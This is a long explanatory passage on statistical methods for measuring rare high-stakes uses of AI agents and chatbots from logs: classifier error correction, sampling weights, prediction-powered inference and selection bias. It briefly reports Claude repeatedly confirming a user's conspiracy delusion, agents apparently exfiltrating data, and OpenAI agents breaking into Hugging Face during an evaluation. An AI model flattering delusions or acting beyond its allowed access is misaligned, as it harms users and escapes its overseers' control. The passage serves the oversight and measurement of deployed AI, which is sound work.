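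A frequency can't be negative, so at least one input must be wrong. The sample may have contained unusually few flags by chance, or the false positive rate in the main data may be lower than in the validation sample. The validation sample had only three errors, so the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. A negative value means the data can't distinguish the frequency from zero. The thing counted may still happen, and the upper end of the interval for its frequency shows how common it could be. An average over several months should include the negative values. If the true frequency is close to zero, roughly half of the months will come out negative by chance, and replacing them with zeros pushes the average up.

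### How precise a corrected figure is

Researchers have to estimate r and f from a validation sample, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. It uses the approximation

variance of t ≈ [variance of q + (1 − t)² × variance of f + t² × variance of r] ÷ (r − f)²

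When the true rate t is 0.1%, the formula multiplies the variance of the sensitivity r by a millionth and the variance of the false positive rate f by almost 1. Checking more ordinary calls therefore improves the estimate far more than measuring the sensitivity precisely. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest sizes its validation samples this way.

If reviewers check a random 10,000 of the million calls in the example, they will find about 10 high-stakes calls and about 10 calls that the classifier wrongly flagged. The corrected frequency is then 0.1%, plus or minus about 0.07 percentage points. If the reviewers ignored the classifier and used only their own count of 10 in 10,000, they would get 0.1% plus or minus 0.06 points, so adding the classifier's million labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, the labels would instead narrow the margin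 to about 0.02 points.

*Prediction-powered inference* gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. It starts from the reviewers' estimate and adjusts it according to whether the classifier flags a larger share of calls in the full data than in the part they checked. In the example, the best adjustment of this kind would give a margin of about 0.05 points. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the checked calls are a different mix from the rest, for instance because the researchers sought out high-stakes ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work with a different mix if r and f are the same in both sets.

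Recent work on these intervals mostly concerns common traits. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with newer estimators in simulations where the true share is between 10% and 90%. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) produces an interval that stays valid even if researchers keep adding human labels until it is narrow enough. In a test on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative, to get an interval ten percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a frequency of 0.1%.

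Intervals that include uncertainty about a classifier's error rates can be very wide, even for common traits. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used AI judges to measure how often language models give authoritarian answers, and their intervals include this uncertainty. One model's corrected rate on open-ended survey questions was 52.4%, with an interval from 34.4% to 100%. On more realistic prompts, another model's corrected rate was 1.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%.

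A corrected estimate can therefore have a larger typical error than the raw one, according to a 2003 result by Greiner that Fiedler (2026) cites in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Pinterest normally reports the raw figure, and its rule of thumb is to correct once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured frequency. But for a very rare context, it takes a large audit to learn whether the classifier's false positive rate reaches that threshold.

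### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

A study of ordinary chat shows how large classifier error can be. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could leave people with false beliefs (reality distortion potential), or in which people handed over to it moral judgements (value judgement distortion potential) or important personal decisions (action distortion potential). The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

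The researchers drew 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion potential. It also rated, on the same scale, four circumstances that might make the distortion worse: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

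Severe reality distortion potential includes the AI confirming a delusion. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly agreed that everyday coincidences proved a conspiracy against the user. Opus gave this rating to 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. The severe forms of the other two were rarer but still above 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%.

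About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues calculate 95% intervals with the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages. Their interval for adopted false beliefs is 0.045% to 0.052%. The same formula gives about 0.072% to 0.081% for severe reality distortion potential. These intervals account only for random error and assume that every label is correct.

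### What the validation leaves open

To check the severity ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus's ratings matched 74% of these labels exactly and were within one level of 96%. The researchers tested the screening model separately on 5,000 conversations, and it kept 88% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it also missed 12% of conversations with severe reality distortion potential, and there were no other errors, their true rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

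False positives could matter much more. Agreement within one level is a poor test of a count of severe cases, because a "severe" rating passes when the human said "moderate", and every such disagreement adds a case to the count. Exact agreement on reality distortion is measured on only 50 of the 350 labels. Opus rated only about 1% of the screened conversations as severe on that scale, so a false positive rate of 1% among them would be enough to produce the whole 0.076%. Fifty labels can't rule that out, because even if all 50 were correctly labelled negatives, the rule of three would only show that the rate is below about 6%.

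To show that false positives add less than a tenth of 0.076%, the researchers would need to show that the false positive rate across all conversations is below 0.0076%. That takes 3 ÷ 0.000076, or about 39,500, randomly chosen negatives without a single error. The screening step reduces this number because a conversation that Haiku has removed can't become a false positive. The researchers could therefore audit only negatives that passed the screen. About 2,900 would be enough (7.35% of 39,500), which is still 58 times as many conversations as one person labelled.

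They could also read a random few hundred of the 1,140 cases rated severe. If 60% of them deserved the rating, the estimated frequency would fall to 0.046%, before any allowance for missed cases. But under the main sample's privacy rules, no person read those conversations. The validation used conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down, and deliberately included a larger share of severe ones. For the severity labels, it used only English conversations. The classifier may make different mistakes on such conversations than on ordinary traffic.

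Sharma and colleagues offer a different argument for the classifiers that detect signs of actual false beliefs and distorted actions. They refined these classifiers until they correctly labeled a handful of real examples, and reasoned that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in the same search. This is some evidence, but the sample is small. Even if five out of five detections were genuine, up to 45% of all detections could still be wrong. The classifiers were also adjusted to fit those examples, so labeling them correctly is weaker evidence of accuracy. The researchers say their method "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

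Human reviewers in a larger audit would also make mistakes. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss more positive cases when such cases are rare. If the 0.076% estimate is right, a random sample of 39,500 conversations would contain about 30 with severe reality distortion potential. If Opus flagged all 30 and a reviewer mistakenly dismissed 10, those 10 would count as false positives, and the correction would lower the estimate by a third.

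Epping and Caplin ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform in which 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive. They varied the share of positives among the cases used for feedback, and whether workers gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. They recommend adjusting that share, asking for probabilities, and recalibrating the answers. Using several reviewers also helps. In Dobi and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three people caught about 3 percentage points more rule-breaking content than one person did, and wrongly flagged 1 to 2 points less.

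### Mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT

OpenAI warned about the same problem when it published its October 2025 estimates, including that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It said small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the reported numbers significantly, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improve. It also said it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

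OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that catches every sick person and wrongly flags only 0.1% of healthy people will still flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI doesn't give the corresponding error rates for its classifiers, so nobody outside the company can correct its figures.

Classifier errors may distort the figures for users more than those for messages. Suppose the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and counts any user with at least one flagged message. These errors would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages. But if each user sends 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, the system would wrongly flag 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how it calculates the user figure from messages, and a system that looked for signs across several messages would make fewer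 errors of this kind. The same arithmetic applies to agents when researchers count any session with at least one flagged call as high-stakes.

### A correction that changed the result

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, measured how often a UK police force's incident logs contain signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. They split 2,977 logs into 3,850 segments, had a small language model label each segment five times, and reviewed 250 segments themselves.

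The model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but the corrected figure was 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. For homelessness, the correction lowered the figure from 9.7% to 2.9%. An interval allowing only for random error would have put the raw substance misuse figure between about 11.6% and 14.0%, well above the corrected figure.

Many of the errors followed patterns, such as treating a night in a hotel or a hospital stay as homelessness, or confusing drinking with drug use. Running the model more often wouldn't have fixed mistakes that it made every time. Corrections sometimes raised the count. The share of incidents with strong evidence of mental ill health rose from 12.1% to 17.1% because the reviewers upgraded many segments that the model had found uncertain.

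Relins and Birks corrected for classifier error by simulation rather than with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For each label the model gave, they estimated how likely a reviewer was to choose each possible label. They then relabelled the segments at random with those probabilities, 10,000 times. This method can't produce a negative frequency, but its probabilities depend on how common the trait is. If homelessness were half as common in another area, a larger share of the model's flags there would be wrong, even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same.

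Their intervals also probably understate the uncertainty about missed cases. The reviewers agreed with the model on all 171 segments it had labelled as having no evidence of homelessness. Resampling 171 correct labels always gives 171 correct labels, so the published interval of 2.1% to 4.0% allows for no misses. By the rule of three, the model could have missed evidence in up to 1.8% of such segments, which is large compared with 2.9%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by starting from a range of possible error rates, so that a group with no observed errors still adds uncertainty. It concludes that 48 checked answers per group were too few for a precise corrected figure.

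### Errors that differ between users

The calculations so far use one false positive rate for everyone, but a classifier may wrongly flag some customers' traffic much more often than others'. Dobi and colleagues show that the correction should then use an average of the customers' rates, weighted by use. Suppose one customer makes half of all calls and the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of them, compared with 0.02% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 0.21%. If the validation sample takes one call from each of thousands of customers, the measured rate will be about 0.02%, and the correction will leave almost all of the error. Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items with the same sampling method as the main data.

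Comparing groups is easier if their error rates really are equal. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which concerns AI-generated drug candidates, points out that subtracting one group's measured frequency from another's then cancels the false positives. With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, true frequencies of 0.2% and 0.1% are measured as 0.28% and 0.19%. The difference is 0.09 points, close to the true 0.1, but the ratio between the groups falls from 2 to about 1.5.

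If the error rates differ between groups, using the same correction for each can rank the groups in the wrong order. In the example below, the classifier catches 90% of high-stakes calls in both groups, but it wrongly flags a larger share of ordinary calls from firms than from individuals. The last column applies the average false positive rate of 0.1% to both groups.

| | True frequency | False positive rate | Measured | Corrected with 0.1% |
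|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| Firms | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.14% |

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, though for a common trait. AI judges marked two language models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them. In biology, where the judges were much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's, one corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In simulations where the gap between the error rates was large enough, the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw scores. Measuring the rates separately for each group avoids this bias but requires a validation sample from every group.

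### Errors that a better classifier can't remove

A classifier can only use what is in the log, and some of the facts that make a call high-stakes are not recorded there. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests of an agent or of a company's defences. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, because a simulated trade and a real one can produce the same record.

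The usual validation doesn't reveal these errors, because a human reviewer who reads the same log will make the same mistake. The classifier could agree with the reviewer every time and still count every test as real, in which case the correction would leave the estimate unchanged.

Researchers need to know what share of apparent cases are tests. If 0.1% of calls look like data theft and between 50% and 95% of those are tests, the real frequency is between 0.005% and 0.05%, a tenfold range. Removing all tests would also be a mistake, since some take place on live systems, where an agent could still do damage.

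Claude also sometimes labelled transcripts as having human involvement when there was none, which pushes the estimate the other way. In Anthropic's manual checks, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right. Human involvement is hard to identify partly because a transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't directing the agent, as when an agent moderates users' messages. A better classifier might learn to recognise that case, but it couldn't distinguish a person's approval from an identically worded one sent by a script.

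If Claude wrongly detected a human in a fifth of the calls that had none, the true share of calls without one would be about 34% (27% ÷ 0.8) instead of 27%. But even when the log shows no human, a customer's staff may review the agent's work before anything depends on it, using software that Anthropic can't see.

Records from outside the log can settle some of these questions. For its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of what the software had done. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as changing code had changed it. Similarly, a payment company's records could show whether a trade or transfer went through, and customers could mark their test accounts. Neither kind of record would show whether the person who approved an action had read it.

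## Sampling that finds rare cases without biasing the count

Careful labels are expensive, and when high-stakes calls are rare, most labels in a random sample go to ordinary calls. Reviewers would find many more high-stakes cases by picking calls that look risky, but such cases are much more common among those calls than in all traffic. Survey statisticians usually solve this problem by giving each call a known chance of selection, higher for those that look risky, and then weighting each finding to correct for the unequal chances.

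### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose researchers select call i with probability pᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the call is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't. The *inverse-probability-weighted* estimate divides one sum over the selected calls by another:

estimated frequency = Σ (yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ pᵢ)

A call with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 calls when selected, so over many samples it counts once on average, like every other call. The top sum therefore equals, on average, the true number of high-stakes calls, and the bottom sum equals the true number of all calls. Their ratio is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks faster than the random error as the sample grows. If the provider knows the exact number of all calls, dividing the top sum by that number removes the bias.

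The method works only if every call has some chance of selection and researchers know what that chance is.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 of a million calls are high-stakes. A risk score flags 10,000 calls, including 800 of the high-stakes ones. The other 200 are among the 990,000 unflagged calls. Reviewers can label 10,000 calls.

A simple random sample would contain ten high-stakes calls on average, give or take about three, so the standard error is about 32% of the estimate. The table shows the effect of splitting the labels equally between flagged and unflagged calls.

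| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| High-stakes calls | 800 | 200 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| High-stakes calls found, on average | 400 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 198 |
| Standard error of the estimated number | 27 | about 200 |

The combined standard error is about 200 calls, or 20% of the true number. A simple random sample would need about 24,000 labels to be as precise.

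Almost all the remaining error comes from the 200 cases that the score missed. In about 36% of samples, the reviewers will find none of these cases, and the estimate will be 800. If they find one, the estimate will be about 1,000, and if they find two, it will be about 1,200. Labelling all 10,000 flagged calls instead of half would barely reduce the error, but a score that caught 950 of the 1,000 cases with the same number of flags would reduce it to about 10%.

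*Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, improves on the equal split by giving each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. Here that means about 1,600 labels for flagged calls and 8,400 for unflagged ones, which lowers the error to about 16.5%. A flagged call would still be 19 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one.

If they used every label on flagged calls, they would count 800 cases with no random error. But the estimate would be 20% too low every time, because unflagged calls could never be selected.

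### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Each day's population is every post that someone viewed. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, the software first gives each post a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk scores come from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the population. The floor ε is a small positive number that gives every post a nonzero chance of selection.

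The software then draws posts with probabilities proportional to their weights. For each post, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. A higher weight makes a small result more likely. This takes one pass through the data, so the software doesn't have to hold tens of millions of posts in memory.

Next, a language model labels the sampled posts. It receives each post's images and text, along with an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a decision with a short reason. The risk score affects which posts the model receives but not how it labels them. Human reviewers check a random subset of the sample.

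To estimate the share of views, the software divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection. The views cancel because they are also a factor in that chance, which leaves

share of views = Σ yᵢ/(sᵢ + ε) ÷ Σ 1/(sᵢ + ε)

where sᵢ is the risk score. A sampled post with a score of 0.8 therefore counts about an eighth as much as one with a score of 0.1.

Finally, a dashboard shows whether a few posts dominate the result. It uses Leslie Kish's approximation to the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights 1/(sᵢ + ε), divided by the sum of the squared weights. The formula is the same as the one for the effective number of users, with weights in place of calls.

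In three policy areas, the share of rule-breaking posts was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in samples drawn by views and risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in these areas and can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topic now cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

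### The simulation

Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues tested the method on 300,000 made-up posts, for which they knew the true rate. Rule-breaking posts received 0.482% of views. Their risk scores averaged 0.8, compared with 0.2 for other posts. The researchers drew 10,000 posts, estimated the rule-breaking share of views, and repeated this 500 times.

They also raised the risk score to different powers. An exponent of 0 ignores the score, 1 is Pinterest's usual setting, and higher exponents favour risky posts more strongly. (The 5% in the table is a calculation from the simulation's score distributions.)

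| Exponent | Rule-breaking posts in the sample | Kish's figure as a share of sample size | Width of the 95% interval, relative to exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1.00 |
| 2 | about 5% | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

Raising the exponent from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. An exponent of 4 found the most rule-breaking posts but gave the worst estimate, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights.

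Kish's figure is a poor guide to precision here. At an exponent of 1, it equates 10,000 draws with only 4,300 draws that ignore the score, but the interval is as narrow as about 34,000 such draws would give. The formula depends only on how uneven the weights are, so it doesn't count the benefit of finding more rare cases. A value near 1% of the number of draws is still a useful warning that the weights are very uneven.

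Dobi and colleagues then made the scores less accurate, as might happen if users started posting new kinds of content. The interval widened by 27% with moderately worse scores and by 63% with much worse ones, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Even the much worse scores were better than using no scores. Kish's figure hardly changed, so Pinterest also monitors how many rule-breaking posts each sample contains.

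### From posts to agent logs

The weighting works the same way for agent calls. One label on a post covers all of its views, but a label on one agent call can't be reliably applied to another by the same agent, because the two can differ completely. The exception is a criterion that depends only on permissions, such as whether an agent can make payments without approval. Researchers could then sample deployments in proportion to their number of calls multiplied by a risk score, and one label would cover every call a deployment made while its permissions stayed the same.

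Pinterest also has risk scores designed for what it measures. An AI provider's existing classifiers may be designed to detect misuse instead, so they could miss an ordinary bookkeeping agent with unsupervised access to a bank account. A score based on an agent's tools and permissions would probably work better.

Companies often save money by keeping only some of their software's records, which also complicates the count. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a system keeps every record from the part users see, 1 in 10 from storage and 1 in 1,000 from a busy cache. OpenTelemetry's newer specification coordinates these choices, so that any request whose cache record is kept also has its other records, and it attaches the sampling rate to the data. Suppose judging an agent requires both a payment record, kept 1 time in 10, and an approval record, kept 1 time in 1,000. With coordination, both are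 kept 1 time in 1,000, so the weight is 1,000, whereas independent sampling would keep both only 1 time in 10,000.

### Cheap labels on everything, careful labels on some

A *two-phase design* collects a measurement that is easy to collect for a large sample and a harder one for a random part of it. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) traces the stratified form, which divides the sample into groups, to a 1938 paper by Neyman. In the worked example, the risk score is the easy measurement and the reviewers' label is the harder one.

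Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations came close to this design, using a small model to screen conversations and a larger one to rate those that remained. But the larger model rated none of the 1,389,164 conversations that the screen removed, so those could not be counted. If it had also rated a random 100,000 of them, and the screen had missed 12% of conversations with severe reality distortion potential, the extra sample would contain about 11 of the missed conversations, each with a weight of about 14. The random error in the estimated number of missed cases would then be less than 4% of the total number of severe cases, though the larger model would have had to rate almost twice as many conversations.

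Prediction-powered inference, the alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, also combines cheap and careful labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it to give valid confidence intervals however bad the predictions are:

estimate = average prediction over all calls + average of (careful label − prediction) over the carefully labelled calls

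The second average corrects the first. If the classifier flags too many calls, the careful labels show by how much. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. The estimate's random error depends mainly on how much the classifier's errors vary from call to call.

For rare cases, this can make the estimate worse. Suppose reviewers in the worked example label 10,000 random calls and treat each flag as a prediction that the call is high-stakes. Their sample will contain about 92 wrongly flagged calls, give or take 10. Because the sample contains only about 10 high-stakes calls, that uncertainty raises the standard error of the estimate from 32% to about 97%.

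*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a number chosen to minimise the error. Here the best number is about 0.08, because only 8% of flagged calls are high-stakes. The standard error is then about 31%, hardly better than ignoring the flags. The labelled calls are still a simple random sample, so only about 100 of them are flagged. The flags help much more when they are also used to choose which calls to label.

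*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a way to find rare cases without biasing the count. Researchers label calls more often where the classifier is unsure, then divide each correction by that call's chance of selection. Li, Zrnic and Candès note in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) that the ideal chance is proportional to the typical size of the classifier's error.

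Researchers who use the same careful labels to improve the classifier and to correct its estimate need to allow for the reuse. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that otherwise the classifier's errors will look too small and the intervals will be too narrow. A team that rewrites its prompt until the classifier agrees with 500 labelled calls needs other labelled calls for the correction. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) finds that the problem takes the same form in survey sampling and prediction-powered inference.

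### Weights that explode

As with the missed heavy user, an unbiased estimate can be almost useless. Suppose reviewers in the worked example label 9,950 flagged calls and only 50 unflagged ones, so each of the 50 has a weight of 19,800. In 99% of samples, they find no high-stakes calls among the 50 and estimate a total of about 800. In most of the other samples, they find one and estimate about 20,600.

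Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in a survey about a presidential candidate's approval. They trained the predictor on very little data, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor, and choosing people by those estimates gave less precise results than choosing at random. The danger is greater for rare contexts, because a classifier may be most confident about the cases it misses.

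The usual remedy is to mix in some plain random sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when it searches for rare failures of language models. If half the draws are plain random, no call can have more than twice the weight it would have in a simple random sample. In the worked example, the maximum weight is then 200, close to the 198 in the equal split. Li and colleagues choose the mixture using estimates of the classifier's errors. In the approval survey, their mixture was more precise than either method alone.

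Dividing the data into groups before sampling often helps too. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated how often deployed classifiers make mistakes. On breast cancer data, 50 labels chosen with a poor score were worth about 46 random ones, but about 83 when chosen with the same score within groups. On handwritten digits, however, grouping reduced the value of 80 labels from about 275 random ones to about 176.

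Researchers could also label a small sample first and use it to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) gives valid intervals for such designs, provided that no item's chance of selection gets too close to zero. That condition matters because, in the worked example, a first wave of 2,500 unflagged calls would contain no high-stakes ones about 60% of the time. A rule that relied only on that wave would then allocate all the remaining labels to flagged calls, although most of the error comes from the unflagged ones.

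### New kinds of use that the score misses

A risk score built on last year's agents may give low scores to a kind of high-stakes use that appeared this year. The weighted estimate stays unbiased, as in Pinterest's simulation, because the new calls still have a known chance of selection. But if 100 of the million calls are of the new kind and the score flags none of them, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged calls will miss all 100 about 60% of the time. If traffic stayed the same and reviewers checked a new sample every day, they would find about 15 such calls in a month.

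The ordinary confidence interval is also misleading when the unflagged sample contains no cases, because its formula then treats the number of missed cases as exactly zero. In the worked example, this gives an interval of about 750 to 850, which excludes the true count of 1,000. Applying the rule of three to the unflagged calls allows for up to 594 missed cases, so the upper limit should be about 1,400.

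Reweighting can't help if the labeller also misses the new use. In Pinterest's simulation, the scores got worse but the labels stayed correct. With real agents, an unfamiliar tool could make both the scores and the model-assigned labels wrong. Reviewers would then have to read a random sample of the calls scored and labelled as ordinary.

### When nobody may read the logs

Privacy rules may forbid researchers from checking results by reading a sample of conversations. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. One group, from Stanford, found that over half of its conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Nobody could read a sample to check this finding, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors caused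 by a badly worded question are therefore "hard to catch".

The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of AI conversations. But people in WildChat use AI more casually and creatively than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude data.

A provider could use a stronger AI model for the careful labels. The correction would then remove the weaker model's errors only as judged by the stronger one, so errors that both make would remain. The provider could also insert artificial calls with known correct labels, though these may be easier to classify than real ones.

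Another option is to read only the logs of customers who consent. The Claude Code part of Anthropic's pilot included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, though the researchers could not see even those sessions. People who refuse can't be sampled, so weighting can't correct for how they differ from those who agree. Customers could instead label a random sample of their own calls and return only the labels, but those with the riskiest agents might be the least willing.

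According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published clusters must meet a minimum size that applies to conversations as well as accounts. A similar minimum could bias the estimate if it applied to each group separately. In the worked example, the unflagged half of the sample contains about one high-stakes call, which represents a fifth of the true total. The minimum would remove that call and leave the estimate about 20% too low. The provider could avoid this by adding up the weighted cases internally and publishing only the total and its margin of error.

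## Samples from one provider and the traffic they leave out

When a provider samples its own logs, calls handled by other companies and some of the provider's own traffic have no chance of being selected. Weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection, but not for the absence of these calls.

### What the logs leave out

The biggest gap is usually other providers' traffic, and customers don't choose providers at random. A bank might choose the one its security team has already approved, while a small trading firm might choose the cheapest.

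Some companies run *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. One reason is to keep sensitive data in-house, so these companies' agents may have access to riskier systems than average. But hobbyists and researchers also run such models, often for harmless experiments, so the stakes of private use could be higher or lower than those of other use.

A provider may also leave out some of its own customers. A contract can forbid it to analyse a business's data, and a study of individuals may cover only people who consent. Johnston and colleagues' estimates of task length, for example, come only from individual accounts that allow training on their data.

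Samples of customer traffic also leave out an AI company's internal use of its models, which may be unusually intensive. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation that such samples would not have included.

### Uses that too few customers share

Privacy rules can hide rare uses even within the traffic a provider samples. A provider may publish only the uses that enough customers share, as Anthropic does with its clusters of tool calls.

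Suppose a sample covers 5,000 customers and the provider publishes only uses that at least ten of them share. The published list then omits any use that fewer than 0.2% of customers have adopted. Together, the omitted uses can involve a much larger share of customers. If 50 different high-stakes uses have five customers each, with no overlap, then 250 customers, or 5% of the sample, have a high-stakes use that the list doesn't show. Merging the 50 uses into one broad category, such as "moves money without approval", would bring them well above the ten-customer minimum.

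Only the provider can count high-stakes calls before small clusters are removed, but outsiders could bound the error if they knew what share of calls the provider had removed. If the removed clusters contain 3% of calls, and 0.1% of the remaining calls are high-stakes, the overall frequency is between 0.097% (if none of the removed calls are high-stakes) and 3.1% (if all of them are). If 5% of the removed calls were high-stakes, the overall frequency would be about 0.25%, and the removed clusters would contain about 60% of all high-stakes calls.

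### How selection causes error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes. For each call in the world, let Y be 1 if it is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't, and let R be 1 if the provider can see it and 0 if it can't. Let f be the true frequency and s the share of all calls that the provider can see. The frequency among visible calls is the average of R × Y divided by s, so

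error = (average of R × Y − s × f) ÷ s

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, which are √(s(1 − s)) for R and √(f(1 − f)) for Y. Dividing by s gives

error = ρ × √((1 − s)/s) × √(f(1 − f))

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The formula is a rearrangement of the error, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the labels are correct.

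Suppose the true frequency is 0.1%, the provider sees 20% of all calls, and the correlation is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 2 × 0.0316, or about 0.032 percentage points, a third of the true value. The provider would measure 0.132% even if it labelled all its calls correctly.

A simple random sample of s ÷ ((1 − s) × ρ²) calls from all traffic would have the same typical error. In this example, that is 10,000 calls, of which only about ten would be high-stakes, even though the provider's sample contains billions.

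If the provider examines a random million of its calls instead of all of them, the ordinary confidence interval is about 0.125% to 0.139%, which excludes the true value. With 100 million calls, the interval is ten times narrower and still excludes it. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large study of the 2016 US election. Even a correlation this small would leave answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400.

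For rarer contexts, the same correlation implies much stronger selection. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.005 and the provider's share of all calls at 20%.

| True frequency | Error as a share of the true value | Share of high-stakes calls that the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 20.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.001% | 316% | 83% |

The range of possible correlations also narrows as the frequency falls. At a frequency of 0.1%, the correlation must be between −0.016, when the provider sees none of the high-stakes calls, and 0.063, when it sees all of them. An intuition about "small" correlations from other fields is therefore a poor guide. It is easier to think about the provider's share of high-stakes calls, because

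measured frequency ÷ true frequency = share of high-stakes calls seen ÷ share of all calls seen

If a provider has 20% of all traffic but only 5% of the high-stakes calls, it will measure a quarter of the true frequency.

The provider can't estimate the correlation from its own sample, since R is 1 for every call in it. Meng points out that this must be true, because anyone who knew the correlation could calculate the error and remove it. In elections, researchers can calculate the error once the official result is known, and Meng suggests using past correlations as a guide to future ones. Nobody has an official count of high-stakes agent calls, so there are no past correlations to use.

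### Surveys that missed by 17 points

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, researchers had a rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of American adults who had received a first dose.

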